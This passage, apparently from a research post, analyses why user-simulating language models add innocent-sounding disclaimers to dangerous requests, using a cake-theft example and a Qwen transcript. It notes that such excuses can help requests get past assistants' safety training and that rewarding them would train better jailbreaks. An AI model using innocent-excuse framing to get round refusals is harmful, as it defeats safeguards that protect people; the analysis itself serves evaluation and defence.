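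Someone who initially thought leakage was ten times as likely as accurate prediction should still favour accurate prediction by about 15 to 1. But this result depends heavily on how the researcher collects the samples. If the 100 continuations come from only five prefills and resemble one another as much as in the earlier sampling example, they provide about as much information as 15 independent continuations, and the ratio of 155 to 1 shrinks to roughly 2 to 1.

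This comparison concerns only the base model, and post-training could add more disclaimers even if the base model already writes plenty. Suppose the disclaimer rate is 8% in the base model, 11% in a chat model without reasoning training and 20% in an otherwise similar model with it. Accurate prediction could then account for the first 8 points, leakage or anticipation for the next 3, and reasoning style for the last 9. Real results might not divide so neatly, because post-training could remove some excuses that the base model would have written, especially dishonest ones, while adding others.

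### Why a disclaimer is not a reversal

Under any of these explanations, the user could still be pursuing the dangerous plan. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts an assistant's turn as declining only if the assistant says it won't or can't do what the user asked. Saying that something is illegal, harmful or unethical isn't enough. By the same standard, a user's claim to be curious doesn't count as abandoning the plan.

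A disclaimer also doesn't change the text before it. Suppose the user who is after the birthday cake writes: "I'll wait until they're all in the garden and start at the back. I'm only curious whether anyone would notice. Which side faces the door?" The second sentence sounds innocent, but the user has already described the method and goes on to ask for help with it. The Qwen transcript follows much the same pattern. Anyone who scored only the paragraph with the disclaimer, or searched the whole text for signs of innocence, would get the wrong idea.

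The disclaimer could make the message more dangerous. People use innocent explanations to get past an assistant's safety training, so a request that includes one might succeed where the bare request would fail. This is easy to check by sending the same generated messages to several assistants with and without the disclaimer and comparing how often they refuse. If the disclaimer lowers the refusal rate, a developer who rewarded a model for adding disclaimers to the messages it writes as the user would be training it to write better jailbreaks.
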